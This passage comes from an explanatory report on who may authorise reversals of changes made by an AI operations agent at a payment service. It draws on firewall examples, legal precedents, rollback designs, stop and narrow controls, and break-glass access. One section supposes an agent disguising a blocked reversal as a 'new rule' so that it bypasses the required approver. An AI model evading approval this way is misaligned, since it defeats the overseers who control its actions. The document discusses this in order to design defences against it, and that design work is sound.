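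The conclusion applies only to decisions that an organisation wants to be binding. The choice of which spare server to use does not need this protection, and some decisions, such as permission for the agent to act alone, should be easy to cancel. The second premise also has limits, because a reversal cannot recall an email that a customer has read.

The argument supports requiring the same authorisation for a reversal, but not stronger authorisation. It also doesn't support comparing a reversal with a fresh change or limiting its reach. Those points depend on what an approver consents to, since approval to lift one firewall block covers only that action.

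### A port that two people closed

On Monday, outsiders start probing network port 8443 on the server where a partner bank uploads its settlement files. The agent proposes closing the port. Moreau, who decides what the internet can reach, approves. Karim Haddad, the head of network operations, decides which connections the service needs. He also approves, believing the bank has moved to another route. On Thursday the bank's weekly upload fails. The agent traces the failure to the closed port and proposes reopening it.

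The gateway should check for itself whether the command is a reversal rather than rely on the agent to declare it. It works out what the command would do, searches the change record for decisions still in force that the command would cancel, and finds Monday's closure. It then looks up who approved the closure and what approval opening a port would need as a new change, which at this company is Moreau's. The reopening has to meet both requirements.

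| Who approves the reopening | Enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The on-call engineer | No | She has neither Moreau's authority nor Haddad's |
| Two on-call engineers | No | There are two of them, but neither matches a department head |
| Moreau alone | No | She could approve a fresh opening, but Haddad also approved the closure |
| The chief technology officer alone | No | She outranks both heads but is one person |
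| The chief technology officer and Moreau | Yes | The officer's authority covers Haddad's |
| Moreau and Haddad | Yes | They approved the closure |
| A policy that lets the agent repair failed connections | No | Nobody judged this port, and neither approver agreed to automatic reopening |

The ruling on the chief technology officer is the most debatable. If the company required two people so that one person's mistake or dishonesty could not change the firewall, one executive should not be able to reopen the port alone. If it only wanted two kinds of expertise, it could reasonably let her decide. The firewall policy should state which reason applies. A successor to Moreau or Haddad could also approve, because the rule compares authority and doesn't require the same people.

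Suppose Moreau and Haddad both agree, but on Wednesday a colleague added a page of customer reports to the program behind port 8443, believing that only internal machines could reach it. The command to reopen the port is the exact inverse of Monday's command, but it would now expose customer data. The agent has to restrict the reopened port to uploads or get separate approval for exposing the reports. A gateway has to check what outsiders could reach after the change, because comparing only the two commands would not reveal this exposure.

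### Older rules about undoing decisions

Ireland's Interpretation Act 2005, as published in the Irish Statute Book, treats a power to make statutory instruments (rules issued under an act of parliament) as including a power to repeal them "in the like manner and subject to the like consent and conditions". So a minister who needed a colleague's consent to make a rule needs that consent again to repeal it.

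French administrative law has a similar principle, parallelism of forms. The Les Carrés Rouge textbook *L'essentiel du droit administratif général* uses it to explain how the administration can reconsider a decision by adopting a contrary act. Revue générale du droit's *Elaboration des actes administratifs unilatéraux* (2020) says French courts also recognise a parallelism of powers, which concerns who has the legal authority to act.

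These rules resemble the demand for equal authorisation, but they match one official procedure with another, so they offer little help in deciding whether an engineer can override an executive's policy. French law also protects people who have gained rights from a decision. According to *Sortie de vigueur des actes administratifs unilatéraux* (Revue générale du droit, 2020), the administration generally cannot retroactively withdraw a lawful decision of this kind unless the beneficiary asks it to, and can usually withdraw an unlawful one only within four months of taking it. At the payment service, by contrast, the reversal rule would not stop two sufficiently senior people from cancelling a fee reduction that a shop had relied on for a year.

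The clearest judicial statement of the principle comes from *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015), a United States Supreme Court case about overtime pay. In letters in 1999 and 2001, the labour department said that mortgage-loan officers were not exempt from overtime rules. In a 2006 letter, under new regulations, it said that they were, and in 2010 it withdrew that letter. It never invited public comment on any of these interpretations.

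A lower court required agencies to invite public comments before significantly revising a settled interpretation of their own regulations. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement, though it agreed that federal law requires agencies to use the same procedures to repeal a rule as to issue it. That principle stops an agency from using an easier process to repeal a binding regulation. But the law exempts interpretations from public comment when an agency first issues them, so a court has no reason to require comments when the agency revises or withdraws them.

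*Perez* is a weaker precedent for the rule's other details. The Court based its reasoning on what the law required for that kind of rule. If an agency had voluntarily invited comments on an interpretation, the exemption would still allow it to withdraw the interpretation without inviting comments again. The same-or-stronger rule depends on the authorisation a change actually received, even if a weaker one would have been enough. The Court also decided only what judges may impose under a statute. It left open whether a stricter procedure would be wise, and a company is free to adopt one.

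*Robert's Rules of Order*, a manual of meeting procedure, makes undoing a decision harder than making it. An ordinary motion needs a majority of the votes cast. Rescinding it takes a two-thirds vote, a majority with advance notice, or a majority of the entire membership. This prevents a small meeting from quietly cancelling what a full one decided. The voting rule doesn't carry over directly, because members of an assembly have equal votes and people in the payment service have different powers. Advance notice is still worth borrowing, so the gateway could notify Moreau and Haddad whenever anyone proposes to cancel their closure.

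Wikipedia's administrators, volunteers who can block users and delete pages, mostly work under a weaker rule. One administrator may reverse another's ordinary action, but should have a good reason and usually discuss it first. The rule is stricter once an action has been reversed, and nobody should simply repeat it. Some actions have stronger protection. For example, an administrator should not lift a block labelled as based on confidential technical evidence without first consulting someone with access to that evidence. The weaker rule suits a website where other volunteers can see and repair most mistakes within minutes, but if a network port is wrongly reopened, an intruder may get in before anyone closes it.

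### When undoing needs different permissions

An agent needs delete permission to remove a customer's record, but to restore it the agent needs permission to read a backup and create records. Someone could have one set of permissions without the other, so critics could reasonably object that requiring the "same" authorisation makes no sense for deletions.

The rule compares the strength of approvals, not the technical permissions that a command uses. The agent needs both the approval and the permissions. *MMLA* (Zou and Donz, 2026) describes a memory for AI systems that separates these permissions. Deleting an entry and rolling one back each require their own permission, and the general write permission does not allow anyone to revive a deleted entry. The same user might hold all three permissions, but an administrator has to grant each one knowingly.

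Deletions also show why N(r) is needed. Suppose a support manager approved the deletion because the customer asked the company to erase her personal data. Restoring that data would put it back into use against her wishes, which at this company needs the privacy officer's approval. If neither the manager's authority nor the officer's covers the other's, the restoration needs approval from both.

### A reversal under another name

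An agent that can't get approval to "reopen port 8443" might request "a new rule for partner uploads" on port 8443. If the gateway recognises a reversal only by its label, the request goes through the ordinary process for new rules and does not go to Haddad.

The organisation can prevent this if it defines a reversal by its effect. A change reverses an earlier one to the extent that it cancels an effect still in force, whatever the change is called. Wu and colleagues likewise define a protected action by the change in the system's state, whichever route leads to it. In Zhu and Wang's design, renaming a revoked grant does not revive it, and the agent needs a new grant from an independent source.

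In *Perez*, the Mortgage Bankers Association made this type of argument, claiming that a department that substantially changes its interpretation of a regulation has in effect amended the regulation. The Court disagreed, partly because an interpretation, unlike a regulation, lacks the force of law. That reason doesn't apply to a firewall, where a rule labelled "new" lets in the same traffic as one labelled "reopened".

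If a reversal is defined by its effect, the agent reverses Monday's decision when it opens port 8444 to the same upload program, because outsiders can reach the program again even though port 8443 stays closed. To catch this, the record of the decision has to state its purpose, such as "no outside machine can reach the upload program", and the gateway has to test whether a change would defeat that purpose. But if the purpose is too broad, such as "keep the payment service secure", almost any change would count as a reversal, including every new connection. Approvers should describe a result that software can check, and a person should decide the cases that the software can't.

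### A requirement that only rises

Suppose an on-call engineer approves a setting, a department head reverses it, and an executive reverses that. Each reversal needs authorisation at least as strong as the last, so the required level can rise but never fall. After a few years, changing a trivial setting might need an executive's approval just because an executive once changed it.

An equal authorisation is enough for a reversal, so two engineers with the same authority could reverse each other indefinitely without raising the requirement. The requirement rises only when someone with more authority than necessary takes part. Recording the capacity in which each person acted can limit this. If the chief technology officer covers an on-call shift, she can approve a routine change with an on-call engineer's authority, and any on-call engineer can later reverse it.

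The raised requirement should also expire. For a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, a reversal would have to meet both A(c) and N(r), and afterwards only N(r). In the firewall case, Moreau could reopen the port without Haddad after that period, but the on-call engineer still could not reopen it alone. Before the period ends, the system should notify the original approvers, who can renew the requirement with an approval as strong as the first. An attacker who waits 90 days would still have to pass the ordinary check for opening a port.

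Repeated reversals should not keep resetting a decision's time limit. In French law, if a court annuls the administration's withdrawal of a decision, the original decision comes back into force, but the administration does not get another four months to withdraw it, even if the decision has flaws that would once have justified withdrawal. At the payment service, repeating an old decision without new evidence should likewise leave the original expiry date in place. The French time limit has a different purpose, because it makes decisions harder to withdraw as people come to rely on them, while expiry makes the agent's changes easier to reverse as the reasons for them go out of date.

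### A wrong approval that is hard to correct

The most practical objection is that senior people make mistakes too. Haddad wrongly thought the bank had moved to another route. The on-call engineer can see this from the logs and could have fixed it in a minute under a weak rule, but under this rule she has to find two busy people before she can repair their error.

Some mistakes need no exception to this rule, because the approval never covered what the agent did. If Moreau and Haddad approved closing port 8443 and the agent closed port 8433 by mistake, nobody approved closing 8433. Reopening it overrides no earlier decision, so it needs only the authorisation normally required to open a port.

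Haddad's mistake is different because he approved exactly what happened, but for a reason that turned out to be false. He and Moreau can correct it as soon as they hear about it, since their approval is as strong as before. The rule doesn't stop people from changing their minds, and its main drawback is the time it takes to reach them. When they approved the closure on Monday, they could have reduced that delay by also approving a reversal in advance, for instance by allowing the on-call engineer to reopen the port to the bank's addresses if an upload failed within the first week. Expiry limits the damage from mistakes that nobody notices for months.

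An exception for every mistaken approval would cover most reversals, because the person who wants a reversal usually thinks the original decision was a mistake. French law has a narrower exception, which allows the administration to withdraw a decision at any time if someone obtained it by fraud. An organisation could treat an approval the same way if the agent's request contained false information and someone other than the person seeking the reversal confirms this.

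Even with these measures, the rule will sometimes keep a bad change in place longer than a looser rule would. If the change is doing serious harm, the delay can do more damage than an unauthorised reversal would.

### Software that refuses to go backwards

Some software doesn't let anyone reverse a change, so it needs no rule about who may do so. Many Android phones store a number in protected memory that rises with certain security updates, and they won't start an operating system whose number is lower. Without this check, called downgrade protection, a thief could install an old version that carries the manufacturer's genuine signature and exploit a security hole that the manufacturer has since closed.

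The phone's behaviour supports one part of the reversal rule, since a valid past approval is not enough to restore the past state. But the phone compares version numbers, not authorisations, so a locked phone can't return to an older version even with the manufacturer's old signature. That would be too strict for the payment service, which sometimes needs to restore an old setting because the new one is worse.

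*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes Rebound, a system for cloud applications that handle confidential data. Earlier protection treats every return to a saved state as an attack. Rebound still blocks unauthorised rollbacks, but it lets a policy authorise a return. An operator can also mark a saved state as ineligible, and the system logs that decision. If the 10:00 copy of the payment database contained a known security hole, an operator could rule it out in advance and leave other copies available.

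Zou and Donz give a more formal account of the rule for an AI system's memory. Each entry has content, version numbers and a protection class, which determines what authorisation later changes need. An ordinary change may keep or strengthen the protection class, but weakening it requires a separate, authenticated permission. Suppose an entry holds the bank account number for a shop's payouts, and the company strengthens its protection after a fraud. If someone later restores the account number from before the fraud, the stronger protection stays.

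They call this property monotone rollback. Their proposition states that a permitted rollback may restore earlier content of the same entry, but cannot lower its version numbers or, without the special permission, its current protection. The proof follows directly from how the software builds the restored entry:

1. It copies only the content from the saved version.
2. It adds one to each of the current version numbers, and refuses the rollback if a number has reached its maximum.
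3. It takes the protection class from the current entry, or strengthens it.

A reversal can therefore restore earlier content under a new, higher version number. A counter with b bits allows at most 2ᵇ − 1 changes, so a 16-bit counter runs out after 65,535 changes. The system must then refuse further changes or move to a new numbering scheme, because restarting from zero would give new versions the same numbers as old ones.

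The proposition assumes that the software follows the rollback rule and performs the authorisation checks. The surrounding theory rests on ten assumptions, including that the initial memory is valid, that the AI model proposing changes doesn't control the software that checks them, that every check uses the same snapshot of the memory, and that each change appears in full or not at all. Zou and Donz present these as conditions an implementation would have to meet, and they have not yet validated one that does.

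Even if every assumption holds, monotone rollback guarantees less than the reversal rule. It stops a restored entry from bringing back weaker protection, but it does not compare the authority behind the rollback with the authority behind the change it cancels. A clerk with the right to roll back entries could restore an account number that two department heads had replaced, as long as the entry's protection allowed it. To prevent that, the department heads' approvals would have to raise the entry's protection class, or the software would have to look up those approvals before each rollback.

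## Emergency rollbacks, stopping an agent, and tightening limits

The best practical argument against the same-or-stronger rule is that it can delay rollbacks. The delay matters most during an outage, because restoring the previous version is often the quickest way to end one.

### Why engineers roll back first

Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, sums up Google's philosophy as "rollbacks are normal". A team that suspects an error in a new release restores the previous one before looking for the cause. The team doesn't have to justify the rollback as long as the record describes the problem. Hilton advises against writing a quick patch instead, because people make mistakes under pressure, and Google has seen hasty patches fail to fix the problem or make it worse.

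The search for a cause is also very hard to speed up. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* therefore judges a team by how soon the service works again for users rather than how soon the team fixes the underlying fault.

Suppose a faulty change at the payment service costs $5,000 a minute, and the approver takes 12 minutes to answer. Waiting costs $60,000, so it is worthwhile only if approval prevents more than $60,000 of damage on average. If one emergency rollback in 50 would cause a further $2 million of damage, the expected damage from not asking is $40,000, and the company does better not to wait. If one in 20 would, the expected damage is $100,000, and waiting is worthwhile if approvers catch more than 60% of the bad rollbacks. In comparison, the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

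Nearly all of that delay comes from people. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* reports that Rebound, its system for authorised rollbacks, added less than a second to simple software builds and less than 5% to complex ones.

Visser, a site-reliability engineer (someone who keeps a large service running), describes rolling back a website while the programmers who wrote the faulty code were asleep nine time zones away. Colleagues were outraged. It was the first rollback in the site's ten-year history, and many engineers had to wait a week for their own changes to go live.

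That rollback can satisfy the no-wider-effect rule even though it removed many people's work to get rid of one fault. If someone approved the release as a unit, undoing all of it affects nothing beyond what that approval covered. The same-or-stronger rule requires consent only from someone with at least as much authority over releases as the original approver, so the sleeping programmers don't have to agree. At Google, the team that releases a version also rolls it back. Ordinary software rollbacks can therefore satisfy both rules without extra waiting. The conflict arises when the person on call has less authority than whoever approved the change, or when other changes have followed it.

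### Stopping, narrowing and undoing

People use "rollback" loosely for three acts. Suppose the payment agent is raising the rate limits of 50 shops before a sale, and an engineer notices that card thieves run some of the shops. She can stop the agent so it raises no more limits. She can narrow its authority, for instance by lowering the highest limit it may set from 2,000 requests a minute to 500. Or she can undo the increases it has already made.

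| Act | What it changes | What the software needs | Who might do it at the payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Whether the agent acts at all | A way to suspend the agent and resume it later | Any engineer on duty |
| Narrow | What the agent may do next | Permissions that can shrink during a task, in every system that enforces them | Any on-call engineer |
| Undo | The live system | Saved states and compensating actions | Someone with the authority that the reversal rule requires |

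Tallam, who sets out the software requirements, treats rolling back changes, stopping an agent and tightening its limits as separate interventions, and considers rollback the most demanding. Google's emergency controls cover stopping agents and tightening their limits. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a "Red Button" that lets engineers pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or withdraw every agent's permission to act without approval.

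More people can be allowed to stop an agent or tighten its limits than to undo its changes, because a mistake usually does less harm. If an engineer wrongly stops the payment agent, staff do its work by hand until someone restarts it. If she wrongly undoes a change, she may reverse a decision others made for good reasons and break things that depend on it. Stopping or limiting an agent is also more urgent, since an agent that makes one bad change a second makes 720 during a 12-minute wait.

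Stopping the agent overrides the executive's permission for it to act alone. She can agree to this in advance by listing everyone who may stop the agent when she sets its autonomy level. Restarting the agent should take more authority than stopping it, because a restarted agent can change the live system again. Whoever restarts it should have the authority to grant its autonomy level. Otherwise, anyone who wanted the agent running could cancel a colleague's stop.

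Narrowing the agent's authority is also different from tightening the live system. Lowering the maximum limit the agent may set affects only the agent, but lowering a shop's actual limit from 900 to 300 can block customers' payments. Lowering the shop's limit therefore needs the usual approval for a change or a reversal, even though it looks like a precaution.

### A stop that does harm

Suppose the agent is moving 1,000 shops' accounts from an old database to a new one, in batches of 50. A program that reads the old database pays out the shops' takings at 02:00, and the agent's last step is to switch that program to the new database. At 01:30, with 400 shops moved, an engineer sees strange error messages and stops the agent. At 02:00 the program, still reading the old database, finds no recent sales for those 400 shops and pays them nothing.

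The stop did harm because the half-finished migration was safe only until 02:00. Requiring approval for stops would still be a poor remedy, because the error messages could have meant that the agent was corrupting every account it moved. In that case, each minute spent waiting for approval would have damaged more accounts.

It is better to plan the migration so that people can stop it safely. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want every agent action to be "highly interruptible". For this migration, that means working in small batches that each leave the accounts usable. The engineer should be able to stop immediately or after the current batch, and her screen should show what each choice leaves unfinished. Whoever approves the migration can also agree in advance that a stop automatically postpones the 02:00 payout. Finishing the migration or moving the 400 shops back would change the live system,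 so someone with the right authority has to decide whether to do either.

Tightening the agent's limits can cause similar trouble. If the engineer withdraws the agent's access to the old database at 01:30, the agent can't move the 400 shops back. A separate recovery program should hold the clean-up permissions, so that restricting the agent doesn't remove them.

### Two procedures for changing an agent's policy

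In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) applies a similar distinction to the written policies that govern agents. The book presents AAM/5C, a model for large organisations whose software components act autonomously. Goujon is a chief technology officer at IBM's consulting business in France. The model is conceptual, with no experimental results or peer review so far.

In this model, a policy engineer drafts any change that widens what agents may do, such as adding a kind of action or raising a ceiling. The "Intent Architect", who sets the agents' goals and the limits of their autonomy, and the "Policy Auditor", who checks the policies and their use, must both sign the change before it takes effect. Either of them can narrow what agents may do immediately, with notification afterwards.

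A single signer can use only controls already in the signed policy, such as lowering a ceiling, so both signers have agreed in advance that either may tighten the rules alone. The change later goes through the ordinary procedure with both signatures. Both signers may be asleep at 03:10, so the payment service should give its on-call engineers the same power.

Goujon's reason is that refusing an action by default creates no new security risk. Refusal can still make a service unavailable, as the stopped migration did, and Goujon proposes tracking this effect. In one of the book's examples, a gateway misclassifies a surge of legitimate traffic as an attack and holds it back. Another component detects less traffic and switches off servers. When the gateway releases the traffic, too few servers are left to handle it.

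In the model, a company returns to an earlier policy by publishing the old text under a new version number, called an epoch. Every permission issued to an agent carries an epoch, and a checkpoint in front of the live system rejects permissions below a minimum epoch. Suppose policy 7 mistakenly lets the agent raise limits to 20,000 requests a minute. The company raises the minimum to 8, which cancels every permission issued under policy 7, and publishes the text of policy 6 as policy 8. If it reused the number 6, the checkpoint would reject every permission issued under the restored policy, and lowering the minimum to 6 to admit them would also readmit the faulty permissions from policy 7.

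The procedure for this rollback depends on whether it lowers or raises the agent's ceiling. Returning to policy 6 lowers it, so one signer could impose the lower ceiling immediately and both could sign the republished text later. If policy 7 had been stricter, returning to policy 6 would widen the agent's authority and need both signatures first. When a new text raises one ceiling and lowers another, the company can lower the second at once and raise the first after both people have signed.

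### Approving a change together with its undo

The 12-minute wait disappears if the approver agrees to the undo when approving the change. Hilton already recommends having a rollback ready before every release. Goujon requires someone to specify how an action will be reversed before an agent takes it alone, and leaves irreversible actions to people. Goujon also aims to complete any reversal within five minutes of detecting the problem.

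Tallam's design goes further by letting a policy that authorises an action under some condition implicitly authorise the compensating action if that condition stops holding. Explicit approval is safer, because an approver can't judge a compensating action she hasn't seen, and an implied permission may have no end date.

For the payment agent's rate-limit change, joint approval could work as follows, with invented values. Sofia Lind is the manager responsible for shops' accounts.

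1. The agent submits the change and its undo as one request. It asks to raise a shop's limit from 300 to 900 requests a minute. The undo sets the limit back to 300 if the bank declines more than 10% of the shop's charges over five minutes, or if the on-call engineer orders it. The permission to undo lasts two hours.
2. The gateway simulates both actions without carrying them out, to confirm that they affect only this shop's limit. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require such a "dry run" mode in any system that agents use.
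3. Lind reviews both actions and signs one record that covers them. She needs the authority to lower the limit as well as to raise it, because the undo also has to satisfy the reversal rule.
4. The gateway raises the limit and notes the setting's new version number.
5. The company's monitoring system, not the agent, measures the declined charges. If they exceed 10%, the gateway confirms that the version number is unchanged and sets the limit back to 300.
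6. The gateway marks the approval as used and notifies Lind. The agent has to ask again before it raises the limit.
7. If nothing triggers the undo within two hours, the permission lapses, and a later reversal needs a new approval.

Without this arrangement, a thief using the extra 600 requests a minute could test another 7,200 cards in the 12 minutes Lind took to answer. Lind could also approve refunds for fraudulent charges in the same record, up to a maximum sum.

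The time limit and the trigger are both compromises. A fraud that starts after three hours falls outside the window, but a month-long window would let the gateway restore a limit that no longer suits the shop. A low trigger may cut the limit during a successful sale because a few customers mistyped their card numbers.

### When others have built on the change

Suppose an hour after the increase, a colleague notices the spare capacity and connects the shop's second website to the same account. The two sites now need 700 requests a minute. The limit is still 900 and its version number has not changed, so the gateway's check passes. Setting the limit back to 300 would block more than half of the legitimate requests, and Lind never agreed to that. The gateway should also check whether anyone has connected anything to the account since her approval, and if so, ask her again.

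The same problem affects software releases. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when AI tools help programmers submit dozens of changes in quick succession, returning to the last good version may also remove bug fixes and security patches. Joyner, McCune and colleagues also note in *Design for Recovery* that rolling back an unstable release can bring security holes back. Approval for a rollback given before those patches existed does not cover removing them.

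Google's engineers propose two alternatives. An engineer can use a feature flag, a setting that switches one part of a program on or off, to disable the faulty part and keep everything else. An AI system could also write and deploy a patch for the fault.

The proposal for AI-written patches seems to contradict Hilton's warning about hasty fixes. Hilton assumed that the previous version was a known, tested state. That version is less useful once dozens of changes have followed, but a patch is a new change that nobody has approved, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no figures on how often such patches work. Where a feature flag exists, it is the better choice, because the approver can agree to its use when approving the original change.

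A rollback can also fail because the old program no longer works with the data. If a new version of the payment program needs an extra column in the database, the old version may not be able to read the altered database. Hilton's solution is to first release an intermediate version that behaves like the old one but can handle the new column. Engineers then alter the database, and only after that release the new features. If either release fails, they can go back one version without touching the database. Hilton also recommends practising a rollback every few weeks, so that engineers discover any problem with it while the new version still works.

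### Ending a series of failed repairs

Podala Narasimha's design includes a circuit breaker that stops an agent after repeated failed repairs. The breaker also helps keep an approved undo usable, because each failed repair takes the system further from the state it was in when someone approved the undo. When the breaker trips, the gateway should undo the payment agent's latest changes wherever the approvals still apply.

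Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to alerts, waits for a set time after each repair and investigates again if the alert hasn't cleared. When it gives up, it posts its investigation history so the engineer who takes over doesn't have to start from the beginning.

Google's safety software can also intervene before a repair fails. If an agent asks to act alone while the risk score is high or the live system looks abnormal, the software holds the action until an engineer approves it. This brings back the wait for approval, but only for the repairs that look most dangerous.

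### Emergency access

Some outages will have no approved undo, so an organisation can provide emergency or "break-glass" access for them. Britive's *Break Glass Account Management Best Practices* (2024) describes break-glass accounts as privileged accounts that organisations often reserve for emergencies. At the payment service, such access could let a named on-call engineer reverse a senior colleague's decision immediately and explain it afterwards.

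As with other reversals approved in advance, this satisfies the same-or-stronger rule if the people with authority over those decisions have signed the emergency policy. myctrl.tools' *SA-8(24) Security and Privacy Engineering Principles* reproduces a security control that forbids recovery actions that lead to a violation of security policy. Under that principle, an engineer may use an exception already in the policy during an outage but may not invent one.

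The organisation has to agree before an emergency who is authorised and how to verify them, as the UK Ministry of Justice's *Break Glass Process* advises. Otherwise, whoever answers the phone has to decide during the emergency whether the caller is really an engineer.

In Oracle's *OCI breakglass part five*, three people have to act together to use an emergency key, and they replace the key afterwards. This protects against one dishonest employee, but finding three people could easily take longer than 12 minutes. The procedure suits a key that controls a company's whole cloud account better than it suits a rate limit.

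One engineer using her own credentials is enough for most reversals, provided that her emergency access covers a single incident, expires within an hour and immediately alerts the original approvers. Someone with at least the approvers' authority should review each use the next day, and ask why the change had no approved undo and whether the next change of its kind could have one. Agents should not have emergency access. Google gives agents identities separate from people's, partly so that agents never perform actions reserved for humans.

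The policy also has to exclude reversals that could do much more harm than the outage. For example, it might let the on-call engineer reopen port 8443 to the partner bank's addresses overnight, but not to everyone. An hour's outage costs $300,000, but opening the port to everyone could let outsiders copy customer records, which the company can't undo.
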